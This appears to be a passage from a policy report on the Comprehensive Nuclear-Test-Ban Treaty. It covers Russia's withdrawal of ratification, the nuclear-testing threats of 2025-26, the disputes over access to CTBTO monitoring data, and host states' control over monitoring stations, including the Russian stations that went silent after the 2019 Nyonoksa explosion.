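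| | Russia, June 2000 to November 2023 | Russia since November 2023 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification in effect | Yes | No | No |
| Seat, vote and dues in the Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to monitoring data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When the Article 18 duty ends | If entry into force is "unduly delayed" | If Russia makes clear it will not join | If the United States makes clear it will not join |
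| Standing at the Article XIV conferences | Full participant | Observer | Observer |
| Can hold up entry into force by not ratifying | No | Yes | Yes |

Koplow concludes that the withdrawal "most likely has no practical legal effect" on Russia's duty not to test. Neither the Treaty nor the Vienna Convention provides for taking back a ratification, but the UN Secretary-General has occasionally allowed states to do so with other treaties. The duty would end if the Duma's vote also counted as a declaration that Russia will never join, but Koplow thinks this unlikely, partly because Putin had asked for parity with the United States, which has the same duty. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, took the same view in an interview with The Insider, saying that Russia would have to withdraw its signature in a separate step.

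Russia did not cite undue delay either, but complained about American conduct. It could have argued that its duty had lapsed because the Treaty had not entered into force after 27 years, an argument open to every other ratifying state. By becoming a mere signatory, it even gave up that argument, since the condition about delay no longer applies to it.

The last two rows of the table show changes that did take effect. Russia now attends the conferences on entry into force only as an observer. It has also gained a veto over the Treaty, which since 2023 cannot take effect unless Russia ratifies again, even if the other eight missing states ratify. This has little effect while those eight are missing. It would matter a great deal if the United States and China ever decided to ratify, because Russia could then ask for something in return for restoring the ratification it gave in 2000.

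### The promise to keep the stations running

The CTBTO annual report for 2025 provides a check on Russia's assurances two years later. In the second quarter of 2025, the Secretariat held a technical training programme in Dubna, a science town north of Moscow, for the operators of Russian stations that record seismic and sound waves. Floyd visited Russia that year, and the officials he met during 2025 included the Russian foreign minister and the head of the 12th Chief Directorate, the part of the Defence Ministry responsible for nuclear weapons.

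Three Russian stations were undergoing major renovation or equipment replacement in 2025: the primary seismic station at Norilsk in northern Siberia and the radionuclide stations at Peleduy and Bilibino, farther east. The Secretariat also made 18 urgent purchases that year for stations that had stopped working properly or might soon, including one for another Russian radionuclide station.

This work is consistent with the promise, since a government that wanted to let its stations decay would have little reason to train their operators or replace their equipment. The Secretariat and station operators around the world completed 13 renovations in 2025, but the three in Russia were among the 49 still in progress. Projects in Australia, Canada and the United States were also unfinished, so the delay is no sign of Russian obstruction. A list of projects also doesn't show how reliably the stations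 sent data. Ratification had never guaranteed the data either, since several Russian stations stopped sending data in August 2019, when Russia's ratification was still in effect.

Cooperation continued into 2026. Floyd told Kommersant in November that Russian experts were taking part in the inspection exercise in Namibia.

### The American position that Russia copied

President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the Treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the Treaty, 51 voted against and one voted "present", leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 needed when all 100 senators take part. Opponents doubted that the monitoring network could detect cheating or that anyone would punish it. Many also worried that the United States could not keep its weapons reliable without testing them.

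The American signature still stands after the vote, and the Treaty remains pending before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A future president could ask for another vote without signing the Treaty again. Several presidents have supported the Treaty, but none has secured another vote.

The United States has meanwhile kept to its 1992 moratorium on nuclear test explosions and continued to support the monitoring network, within funding limits set by Congress. In 2025 it was one of 13 states that gave the Commission voluntary payments or help in kind on top of regular dues. That year the Secretariat was testing a new system, based on an American contribution, for tracking the condition of the stations. The US national data centre also supplied a new program for analysts, which 25 other national centres tried. Renovations were completed at American stations on Guam and Wake Island.

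This record supports Russia's claim that a state can stay out of the Treaty and still take part in its work. It also weakens the complaint about an imbalance, because ratifying a Treaty that was not in force had placed almost no extra burden on Russia. Both Russia and the United States paid dues, hosted stations and had a duty not to test. The imbalance was mainly in political commitment, because Russia had agreed to accept the ban permanently if it took effect and the United States had not.

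The Carnegie Endowment (2023) also objects that the United States is only one of the states whose ratification is missing. US ratification would probably not persuade the others to follow, and India and Pakistan pay more attention to each other than to Washington. Carnegie adds that China would welcome other states leaving the Treaty. China carried out only 45 tests before signing, about one for every 23 American tests, so it may have more to learn from new ones.

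### Parity or a step towards testing

Many analysts largely accepted Moscow's explanation. Podvig told The Moscow Times (*Why Russia deratifying nuclear test ban treaty doesn't mean imminent disaster*, 2023) that if Russia had wanted to test, it would probably have left the Treaty completely. A commentary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Kuramitsu quotes, argued that the decision would not alter Russia's incentives, doctrine or forces. RSIS's *Russia's Revocation of its Ratification of the CTBT* (2024), from a Singapore research school, describes the step as a calibrated response to the United States that was unlikely to bring escalation. On this view, Russia chose the gesture because it could draw attention to its nuclear arsenal during the war in Ukraine without losing the monitoring data or breaking the ban.

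Others saw the law as preparation for further steps, whatever its immediate effect. *Another blow to arms control*, from the European think tank ECFR, compares the law with Russia's treatment of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which Russia first suspended, then violated and finally left. On this view, withdrawing ratification of the test ban could likewise lead to Russia withdrawing its signature, threatening a test or carrying one out. Putin's refusal at Valdai to rule out a test gives this argument some support. Canada's delegation to a UN meeting said that the Russian decision undermined the Treaty's objective.

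Richard gives another reason to doubt the parity claim, arguing that Russia has probably been carrying out very small nuclear tests for years. The US State Department reported in 2019 that Russia had probably conducted "nuclear weapons-related tests" at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya at some time between 1995 and 2018. If so, Russia was already secretly doing what its ratification was supposed to rule out, and the law changed little. Russia denies testing, and nobody outside the US government has confirmed the charge. The report's wording could also cover experiments whose status under the ban is uncertain.

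The timing better supports the parity explanation. Eight months before the law, Putin said that Russia would test only if the United States tested first, and officials repeated this condition afterwards. If the government had wanted more freedom to test, it could have gained it at once by withdrawing Russia's signature. But parity is not a reassuring policy if the United States starts to talk about testing.

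### The threats of late 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both denied. Around the same time, Russia claimed successful trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, the Poseidon. Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) discussed these events in the context of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, which was due to expire in February 2026.

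It was unclear what Trump had ordered. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the matter. According to *Moscow's new nuclear blackmail*, a Ukrainian commentary from Hvylya, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plan concerned subcritical experiments, not nuclear explosions.

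Russia responded within a week. On 5 November Defence Minister Andrei Belousov recommended immediate preparations for full-scale tests on Novaya Zemlya, according to Novaya Gazeta Europa's *Russian defence minister recommends preparations be made for return to nuclear testing* (2025). Putin instead told the ministries and secret services to gather information and submit proposals on possible first steps, an instruction quoted in CSIS's *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling*. Novaya Gazeta Europa's *Testing times* (2025) notes that Russia has not tested a nuclear weapon since the Soviet Union ended. The last Soviet test was in 1990.

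Floyd answered on 30 October, before Belousov spoke. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2025) said that any nuclear test would be harmful and destabilising, and invited leaders, in Trump's phrase, to work together "on an equal basis" towards ratification. It also said that the network would detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere. That is a strong deterrent message, but the evidence does not support it for very small explosions.

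In November 2026, a year after the threats, neither government had announced a nuclear test explosion. Rusten (2026) notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that all five nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have had declared moratoria since signing the test ban in 1996. Russia's Foreign Ministry said in September 2026 that Moscow still observed its moratorium, according to the state outlet RT. The United States continued its non-nuclear work. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced another underground chemical explosion in Nevada on 30 September, again to improve detection of small tests.

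The threats have continued, however. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that even considering new tests was dangerous, the Associated Press reported. In October Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, argued that an American test would probably lead other states to test, though he expected Congress and the public to strongly oppose one. Ulyanov told Kommersant in November that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. He said Russia did not want a return but would respond if the United States or another state tested.

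Russia's withdrawal of ratification did not affect this exchange. Belousov could have made the same recommendation in 2022, and Russia would have had the same duty under Article 18. The danger comes from Russia's policy of matching American tests, because Moscow has to decide what counts as one. Washington already says that Russia and China have tested in secret, and Trump based his order on that charge. Each government can therefore present its own first explosion as a reply to the other's, and a dispute over a subcritical experiment or a very small blast could be enough to set off testing.

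## Who may see the monitoring data

The Treaty guarantees only states access to the monitoring data, and the Commission has extended access to others slowly, mostly after disasters. If the United States accused Russia of a small underground test, both governments could study the network's recordings within hours. A university seismologist would first have to apply for them and sign a contract, and a journalist would have to rely on what the Secretariat or a government chose to publish.

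### Raw data, bulletins and public statements

The phrase "CTBTO data" can mean raw station data, analysed bulletins, screened bulletins or public statements, and each goes to a different set of people.

Raw data are the measurements themselves. A seismic station sends a record of ground motion, and a radionuclide station sends about one spectrum a day, which shows the radioactive isotopes in its air sample and the amount of each. *A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) reported that about 90 percent of stations delivered their data to Vienna within 30 seconds of measurement.

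Analysed bulletins include the automatic event lists and the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The reviewed bulletins for 2000 and 2001, the first two years of distribution, contained 39,815 events, according to the CTBTO's *Two years of distribution of IMS data and IDC products* (2008). Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, put the first automatic list an hour and a half behind real time and the second four hours behind. Radionuclide reports take longer, about three days from the end of sampling.

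The screened bulletin leaves out events that look natural or otherwise harmless. Software generates it automatically from the reviewed bulletin, as Villagran-Herrera, Graham and Mialle (2025) note in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*. The most effective screening test, which Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) explain in *CTBTO*, compares two measures of an event's magnitude, one from waves that pass through the Earth's interior and one from waves that travel along its surface. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same interior-wave magnitude, the explosion will have the smaller surface-wave magnitude. The software also considers how deep the event was and whether it happened offshore.

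An event can stay on the screened list simply because the criteria could not exclude it. The list is still the closest thing the Secretariat produces to a shortlist of possible explosions, which is probably why the Commission keeps it from outside researchers.

Public statements are press releases, web pages, interviews and articles by staff. They give the Secretariat's summary of an event but not the underlying recordings, as happened in 2026 with the disputed event of June 2020.

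| | States Signatories | Researchers under contract | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw station data | All, in near real time | Only what the project needs | No access through the Commission |
| Analysed bulletins | All | Only what the project needs | Event lists, through a seismological centre in Britain |
| Screened bulletins | All | None | None |
| Public statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |

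The British exception is the International Seismological Centre, a non-governmental body that merges earthquake reports from agencies around the world. As Coyne and colleagues note, the Secretariat gives it the Reviewed Event Bulletin, and anyone can consult the centre's own *ISC Bulletin* free of charge. The *ISC Bulletin* lists the event locations calculated in Vienna beside those of other agencies. Only the Treaty's member states can use the centre's more powerful set of search tools, which includes one for requesting recordings.

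### The Treaty's rules and the decision of 1998

Article IV of the Treaty gives every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", regardless of how much it pays or how many stations it hosts. A party may also ask the data centre for an expert analysis of a particular event, which is free if the effort is reasonable. The result counts as that state's own product, but all the other parties may see it.

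Other provisions restrict access. The organization must protect the confidentiality of "information on civil and military activities and facilities" that it learns about through verification. A state that receives data in confidence must keep them confidential and use them only in connection with its rights and obligations under the Treaty. But Article IV also rules out any interpretation of the Treaty that restricts "the international exchange of data for scientific purposes".

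The negotiators did not settle whether earthquake recordings are confidential, or whether anyone other than a party to the Treaty may have them. Both sides in the later disputes could therefore cite the Treaty.

All these rules refer to States Parties, so the Commission needed a rule for the years before entry into force. It adopted one in Vienna on 13 November 1998, the last day of its seventh session, in a one-page document, the CTBTO's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998). The draft is dated the first day of the session, so the states seem to have settled the matter within the week. The CTBTO press release on the session focused on the 1999 budget and did not mention access. Pakistan, which had not signed the treaty, attended only as an observer and would get no data.

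In practice the Commission gives its members the access to data that the Treaty promises to parties. In a 1998 text advertising the benefits of signing, the CTBTO promised all signatories equal and timely access to all data. This arrangement is generous to states that have not ratified, and it caused resentment in the tsunami dispute.

The Commission later dealt with scientists. The Secretariat wanted outside specialists to help improve the network, and they could hardly do so without data. The CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* set these conditions:

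- A contractor gets only the data needed for the task, and access ends with the contract.
- No more than three named people per contract may request data.
- The contractor should not pass the data on to third parties.
- Screened bulletins are excluded, as are products for specific verification cases.
- The Secretariat must receive a copy of any paper or presentation in advance. If it raises no objection within five working days, the contractor may publish.

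The review before publication is fairly light. The Secretariat checks only that a paper is limited to scientific achievements, and if it does not reply, the paper is approved. The ban on sharing data with others is a bigger obstacle, because a colleague who doubts a result cannot get the recordings from the author.

### The tsunami dispute

Before December 2004, the members had discussed wider sharing for years. Workshops in London, Berlin and Sopron, in Hungary, had considered using infrasound to warn aircraft about volcanic eruptions and seismic data to direct relief after earthquakes. The only result was a decision in 2002 to release old seismic data to the International Seismological Centre. Randy Bell, who later directed the data centre, said in an interview with Oleson (2015), in *Beyond the bomb*, that some people had worried at the time that the data "were for test monitoring purposes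 only".

On 26 December 2004, 78 stations of the network detected the earthquake off Sumatra that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami. Indonesia, Thailand and several other affected countries had national data centres and received the data in near real time. India, one of the countries hit hardest, received none because it had not signed the Treaty. But the data did not protect the countries that received it, because the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system and the national data centres, set up to look for nuclear tests, had no means of evacuating beaches. To be useful, the data had to go directly to the people who issue tsunami warnings.

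The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* gives the fullest account of the argument that followed in Vienna. The Treaty obliges the Secretariat to make all data available "to all States Parties", and some members read this as excluding everyone else. The United States and others replied that the Treaty did not explicitly forbid giving data to other organizations. Their reading of the text was stronger, since a duty to supply one group does not in itself prohibit supplying another. The confidentiality clauses give the narrower reading some support, but they protect information about civil and military activities, not about earthquakes.

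Some members also feared that the Commission would drift from its main task and become a natural disaster service. Some worried about its legal status. The Secretariat was officially only testing the system, but a warning service needs data continuously, so sharing data would bring the network closer to full operation before the Treaty was in force.

Brazil and Argentina, which had both ratified the treaty, objected to a continuous service on political grounds. The United States was among the main beneficiaries of the data but had not ratified, and the Bush administration had asked Congress for about $4 million less than the US share of the coming year's budget. Brazil and Argentina argued that a continuous service would give the United States everything it wanted from the network and remove a reason to ratify. A Western diplomat told the Arms Control Association that this was "the wrong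 issue to play politics with".

The complaint about free-riding was fair, but withholding data from tsunami centres was a poor remedy. It would hurt people on the coasts of the Indian Ocean, while the United States, as a signatory, would keep receiving the data.

China and Israel, which had usually taken a strict view of confidentiality, did not oppose this release. On 4 March 2005 the Commission approved a trial in which the Secretariat could send current data from its seismic and hydroacoustic stations to tsunami warning organizations recognised by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. Current data had never before gone to anyone other than a signatory. The members limited the release to tsunami warning, left the confidentiality question open for further study, and said that the work must not "divert or change" the Commission's task. In a confidential paper, the Secretariat estimated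 that the work would cost at least $250,000 a year, about 0.25% of the 2005 budget.

The members made the arrangement permanent in 2006. By April 2011 the Secretariat was supplying eight warning centres, and by 2014 centres in 11 countries had agreements and were drawing on about 110 stations. In 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign such an agreement. According to the CTBTO, the Japanese authorities said after the March 2011 earthquake off Japan that the data had helped them issue warnings within a few minutes.

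In 2005, most observers in Vienna doubted that sharing data for tsunami warnings would set a precedent for other uses. They were largely right, because the tsunami agreement covered only waveform data (the seismic and hydroacoustic recordings). When the 2011 earthquake in Japan crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, the most useful data came from the radionuclide stations, and the members had never agreed to share that data.

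### Fukushima

On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, the radionuclide station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the Fukushima plant, detected radioactive material. Stations in eastern Russia detected it on 14 March, and it reached the west coast of the United States two days later. The Secretariat sent the readings to the member states every day but could not publish them, even though the public wanted to know how far the plume had spread and how dangerous it was.

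Butler reports in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out* that the members had given the Secretariat a mandate to release radionuclide data about nuclear tests but not about reactor accidents. Oddly, this left the Secretariat freer to speak about nuclear tests, which are politically explosive, than about a public health emergency. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director for disarmament, wanted the opposite, telling the Columbia Journalism Review (*Nuclear knowledge*, 2013) that states need secrecy when they suspect a nuclear test, but that releasing relevant data after a nuclear disaster was "a no brainer".

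The Secretariat's lack of a mandate did not restrict the member states in the same way. The Treaty makes each state responsible for its own use of the data, and governments disagreed about what this allowed. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish defence researcher who had once run radionuclide development in Vienna, thought Swedish law let his country use the data as it liked, though he called their confidentiality a "grey zone". Gerhard Wotawa of Austria's weather service believed Austria had the right to use them. The Austrian government decided to publish the data after what Kmentt described as a very short discussion.

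| Who | What they made public |
|---|---|
| Austria's weather service | Maps of the plume's predicted spread, from the first week, and summaries of the stations' detections |
| Germany | Data from the network; daily requests to its radiation protection agency rose from about 30,000 to 1.3 million |
| The Philippines | Measurements from the network's station at Tanay |
| The Secretariat | A general account, in April, of when and where stations had detected the plume |
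| International Atomic Energy Agency | Later, raw monitoring data from Japan and 38 other countries, most of it supplied by Japan under a separate convention on nuclear accidents |

Austria released summaries of the data. *Accident in the Japanese NPP Fukushima* (Wotawa, 2011), a bulletin of 25 March, reported that 24 stations had detected radioactivity from the plant, including one in Stockholm. Its maps showed iodine-131 crossing the Pacific, North America and then Europe. Outsiders could use the maps to follow the plume, but they could not redo any of the calculations.

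The data were also less secret than the dispute suggests. According to the CTBTO, 120 states and more than 1,200 scientific and academic institutions were receiving data and analyses in March 2011, and it was admitting more institutions on request. By April, 130 states and 1,300 institutions were receiving them. After requests on 17 March, the Secretariat also began sharing data with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization. Thousands of specialists could probably see the readings while the public could not, so one willing government was enough to make the main findings public.

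The Commission has since made its help in such emergencies routine, so the Secretariat would no longer have to improvise. According to the CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response*, the Commission joined the committee that coordinates international organizations' response to nuclear accidents in 2012. Under the committee's joint plan, the radionuclide data go to agencies that advise governments and the public. People would still learn about a new plume from those agencies or from their own governments.

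### How researchers get data now

A scientist who wants recordings for a study applies to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, which the Secretariat runs for outside research. According to the CTBTO's *vDec*, the applicant fills in a web form and sends a description of the project and the purpose of the data. The Secretariat checks that the project is scientifically viable and fits its policy. Then everyone taking part in the research, and the person legally responsible for their organization, must sign a confidentiality contract.

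Academics who use the data, such as those studying whales, work under a policy that the Commission wrote for contractors hired to improve the network. Access is generally open to organizations but not to individuals. No more than three people may request data, and they must state their nationality. The Secretariat supplies data only for a set period and area. Researchers pay nothing and may publish their findings, but not the raw data.

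The CTBTO reported 28 active contracts at the end of 2025, with 60 users in 13 countries. These are small numbers for a worldwide network with about 30 years of archived data. More than 2,100 people took part in the Commission's scientific conference that year.

Many of the 1,300 institutions that the Secretariat counted in 2011 probably did not need a contract, because a signatory can authorise staff at its national data centre and other institutes to use the data directly. This helps to explain the high count. A scientist's access may therefore depend more on a cooperative government than on a good research proposal.

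Scientists in countries that have not signed the treaty cannot request the data through their own governments. *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015) reports that the Commission hoped they would find partners elsewhere who could help them get some of it. Nine people from India and 12 from Pakistan had registered for the Commission's conference that year. Lassina Zerbo, then Executive Secretary, had urged Indian institutions to start by cooperating on science, which he hoped would build trust and perhaps lead India to join the exchange of data.

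### Open data and its critics

During the Fukushima crisis, De Geer told Butler that "all this should be totally open". The best reason for openness is that it would allow independent checking. Governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test, and both the accuser and the accused have an interest in the answer. If the recordings were public, seismologists with no stake in the dispute could repeat the analysis and show their work. At present, researchers can publish their conclusions but not the raw data behind them.

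Defenders of the current rules can reply that the member states already check one another. Rival governments receive the same data, so any of them can challenge a false claim by another. Bell told Oleson that sharing the data gives states a "common trust and understanding" of the measurements, which helps even countries with their own good sensors when they negotiate.

That reply holds only if members can use the data they receive, and many have not been able to. In 2011, more than 50 of the 183 signatories were not receiving data. In 2022, the Secretariat started a programme to give every signatory a working national data centre. By the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO, 17 states had set up or revived a centre and 13 had opened or reactivated the accounts needed for access. A small state without seismologists might learn more from a published university study than from the raw data it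 has a right to receive.

Openness can also improve the monitoring. A method that a whale researcher develops to detect faint calls may also detect faint explosions. Bell makes this argument for the research contracts, and it applies even more strongly to open data, because the Secretariat cannot know in advance who will have the useful idea.

Much of the case for restricting access is that monitoring depends on the consent of the host states, which own and operate the stations. Some of the sensors pick up more than explosions. Hydroacoustic stations record ships, and the CTBTO advertised in 1998 that they could help locate submarine accidents, which a navy might prefer to keep private. Radionuclide stations detect gas from nuclear power plants and from factories that make medical isotopes. A host that disliked the publicity could interrupt the data, leaving the Commission with less to share.

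Releasing the data after a delay would answer much of this objection. A ship's location matters far less after a year, and the members accepted the same reasoning in 2002 when they released old seismic data. Outsiders could still check a government's claim, though too late to influence the first days of a crisis.

Critics of openness also fear false alarms. The data centre's analysts review 100 to 300 new events on an ordinary day and more than 1,000 on some days, and most are earthquakes. An amateur with the automatic lists could easily mistake a quarry blast for a test. Wotawa scaled his maps to show very small concentrations, so he had to explain that a detection did not mean a harmful level of radiation.

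Experts misread data too. Early in the Fukushima crisis, De Geer inferred from the mix of isotopes that no large meltdown had yet taken place, although he expected new data that might change his conclusion. It later emerged that the fuel in three reactors had melted within days of the earthquake. The first samples from near Tokyo were also unusable, because radioactive material had contaminated the filters during handling. But these mistakes happened while access to the data was restricted. Secrecy does not prevent errors, and it leaves fewer people able to correct them. Earthquake agencies routinely publish automatic locations and revise them later, and the public has come to accept the corrections.

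A more serious objection is that publication could weaken the states' monopoly on judging compliance. "We don't decide whether an event is nuclear or non-nuclear in nature," Bell told Oleson. Governments with opposed interests can all accept the Secretariat's measurements partly because it accuses nobody. Publishing a seismogram would not change this, but publishing the screened bulletin might, because newspapers would treat each event left after screening as a suspected test and expect the Secretariat to explain it. That is a good reason to keep the screened lists closed even if the raw data become public.

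Restricted access also rewards states for signing. Zerbo said in 2015 that many developing countries did not see test monitoring as a priority, and that the Commission had to offer them other uses for its technology. Access to the data may well have attracted some of them, and it gives members a reason to keep paying. It has not persuaded India, Pakistan or North Korea to sign, and their signatures are required for the Treaty to enter into force.

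All these arguments have limited force for seismic data, because so much of it is already public. Seismologists have long shared recordings, and the International Seismological Centre builds its open bulletin from the data of agencies around the world. Some of the Commission's auxiliary stations belong to larger scientific networks that publish their recordings online, such as the one the US Geological Survey helps to run. Many instruments outside the Commission's network detected North Korea's tests. An outsider can often examine a suspicious tremor without the Commission's data, although its stations may be closer or more sensitive.

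The radionuclide data are much harder to replace. About eight weeks after North Korea's February 2013 test, the station at Takasaki collected xenon whose isotopes matched an explosion on the date of the test, and a Russian station near the test site also found traces. According to Auer and Prior, who both worked for the Commission, no other organization detected radioactivity that it could attribute to the test. The public learned of the findings because the Secretariat chose to announce them.

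## How host states control the stations

Under Article IV of the Treaty, host states own and operate every station and laboratory in the monitoring network, although the same paragraph puts the network under the Secretariat's authority. A host can delay a station's construction for decades and, once the station is running, can cut its link to Vienna or leave a fault unrepaired.

### Who runs a station and who pays

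Governments often give the work to a scientific institute. Iran's International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology built the country's primary seismic station under a contract with the Secretariat, according to the CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*. States can also take responsibility for stations outside their territory. University of Alaska Fairbanks technicians installed the last American station, in Antarctica, and it was certified on 5 October 2026, according to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

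Local staff maintain the power supply, replace broken parts and, at radionuclide stations, handle the samples. According to Aust and colleagues, a blower at these stations forces at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a paper filter to collect radioactive particles. After 24 hours the filter goes to a detector, which measures the gamma rays it emits. If nobody services the blower or the detector, there is no sample for that day.

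The Commission pays operators to run and maintain most stations under "post-certification activity contracts". In 2025 these contracts covered 170 certified stations and gas-sampling systems. The Treaty would also let a host pay some of these costs itself and deduct them from its annual contribution, reducing it by up to half.

Primary seismic stations send data continuously, while auxiliary stations send data only when the data centre requests them. The host pays for running, repairing and guarding an auxiliary station. The Commission pays only for authenticating the data and sending them to Vienna, which usually includes a computer and a backup power supply at the site. Aust and colleagues write that the stations were divided into two classes for purely economic reasons, because continuous transmission from remote places cost more in the 1990s. Transmission has since become cheaper, but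 hosts still pay for repairs.

The CTBTO acknowledges that these bills are a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations do not belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay for such stations. Two in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations in 2025, and the Secretariat took steps to stabilise others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka. When an auxiliary station stops sending data, a lack of money is often a more likely cause than a political decision.

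### Where a host can delay or stop a station

A station depends on the host's cooperation from the choice of site to the latest repair.

| Stage | What the host controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The site, the permits and the contract for the work | At the end of 2025 work had not begun on 13 planned stations |
| Radio frequency | A licence from the responsible ministry | Aust and colleagues reported frequent delays in 2008 |
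| Customs | Clearance of equipment, and taxes on it | The Secretariat delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025 |
| Certification | Test data, and changes to equipment that falls short | Chinese stations began sending data in January 2014, but the first certification came in December 2016 |
| Communications link | Electricity and, in eight states, a locally managed part of the network | Long power cuts and work at some sites helped to keep availability at 96.6% in 2025, below the 99.5% target |
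| Repair visits | Entry to the country and to the site | Teams visited 18 stations in 2025, including two in China |

Few of these delays require a political decision. Customs officials can hold a detector in a warehouse over a tax form, which stops the station from sending data just as a minister's order would.

Hosts have the most power at the construction stage, because the Treaty's annex fixes each station's location. States could change a location after entry into force, but only with the agreement of the states directly affected. If a host refuses to allow construction, the Secretariat cannot decide on its own to build in a neighbouring country.

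Progress at the missing sites has been slow. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2019) showed 297 certified facilities and 25 in planning in March 2019. By the end of 2025, the certified total had grown by only ten, and seven radionuclide, four infrasound, four primary seismic and three auxiliary seismic stations had not reached construction. The causes probably vary, but politics is clearly one of them. The CTBTO credited "political agreements" and outreach for recent progress in states where there had been little or none.

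### Facility agreements and the duty to send data

The Commission tries to reach a facility agreement, or a similar arrangement, with each host government. These agreements cover matters such as maintenance and upgrades, and exempt the Commission from taxes and customs duties. According to the CTBTO, 50 of the 89 host states had signed one by the end of 2025, and 42 of these agreements were in force. Indonesia's took effect that year, and Côte d'Ivoire signed one in March 2026.

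The CTBTO gave the same two figures for July 2023. They are hard to reconcile with Indonesia's new agreement, but they have evidently changed little. Aust and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the Commission had agreements with more than 90 percent of its hosts, so they must have also counted looser documents.

No single document governs the 39 hosts that have not signed a facility agreement. The 1996 resolution does not oblige a host to send data, so the Secretariat relies on contracts with operators, the host's own laws and permission for each shipment or visit. China is the most important example. The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists China's facility agreement as still "to be concluded", yet six of the country's 12 facilities are certified. A contract can specify what a Chinese institute will do and what the Commission will pay, but the institute cannot exempt equipment from customs duty or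 make promises for its government. Eight other hosts have signed facility agreements that are not yet in force.

The Treaty does not oblige host states to send data until it enters into force. Its Protocol (full text in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*) would then require "uninterrupted data" from primary seismic stations and require hosts to let the Secretariat check their equipment. Article IV would forbid hosts to interfere with the verification system.

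A facility agreement can create a separate duty. Aust and colleagues describe these agreements as covering provisional operation and the supply of data, so a host that switched off a station might be breaching its agreement with the Commission. The Commission could protest, or stop paying an operator that had not done its work, but it has no Executive Council to take up the case. The general duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose might cover a signatory that dismantled its stations, but it would be hard to apply to a few days of missing data.

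### Russia after the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa missile test site, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the nuclear agency Rosatom. *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, from the University of Vienna, records that radiation in Severodvinsk, 25 kilometres away, briefly rose to about 18 times its normal level. In *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), the arms control specialist Joshua Pollack reports American researchers' conclusion that a small reactor in an experimental cruise missile had very probably exploded.

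The radionuclide stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data two days after the explosion. Bilibino, in the far east of Russia, and Zalesovo, in southern Siberia, followed on 13 August. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that five stations stopped sending data. The fifth was probably Peleduy, which the Commission's head, Lassina Zerbo, later named as one of two stations that had resumed sending data.

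The Secretariat contacted the operators at once, according to *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019). The Fiji Times reported that Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov instead said that Russia sent the data voluntarily and that the matter was none of the Commission's business. He was right that the Treaty did not oblige Russia to send the data, but if the network had merely failed, he had little reason to raise the point.

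Peleduy and Bilibino were working again by 20 August. The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) quotes Zerbo as saying that the two stations were "backfilling data", or sending what they had missed, and as praising the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. VOA's *Silence Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Deadly Blast* reports that the Commission did not comment that day on Dubna or Kirov.

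The timing is the best evidence that someone switched the stations off. Zerbo published a simulation in which the wind would have carried any radioactive plume to Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on 11 August and Zalesovo on 13 August. Dubna and Zalesovo stopped on the day the plume would have arrived, and Kirov stopped the day before the plume would have reached it. According to Pollack, his colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another, and even less likely to do so just after a nearby accident.

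That calculation rules out a coincidence of separate breakdowns, but not a shared fault. Stations in one country may depend on the same communications equipment, and Russia blamed the network. But a shared fault would probably have stopped them all at once, and these stations stopped on at least two dates three days apart. Bilibino fits neither explanation well, since it lay outside the area the simulation covered. Deliberate interruption remains the likelier explanation for Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, though the evidence for it is weaker at Bilibino and Peleduy.

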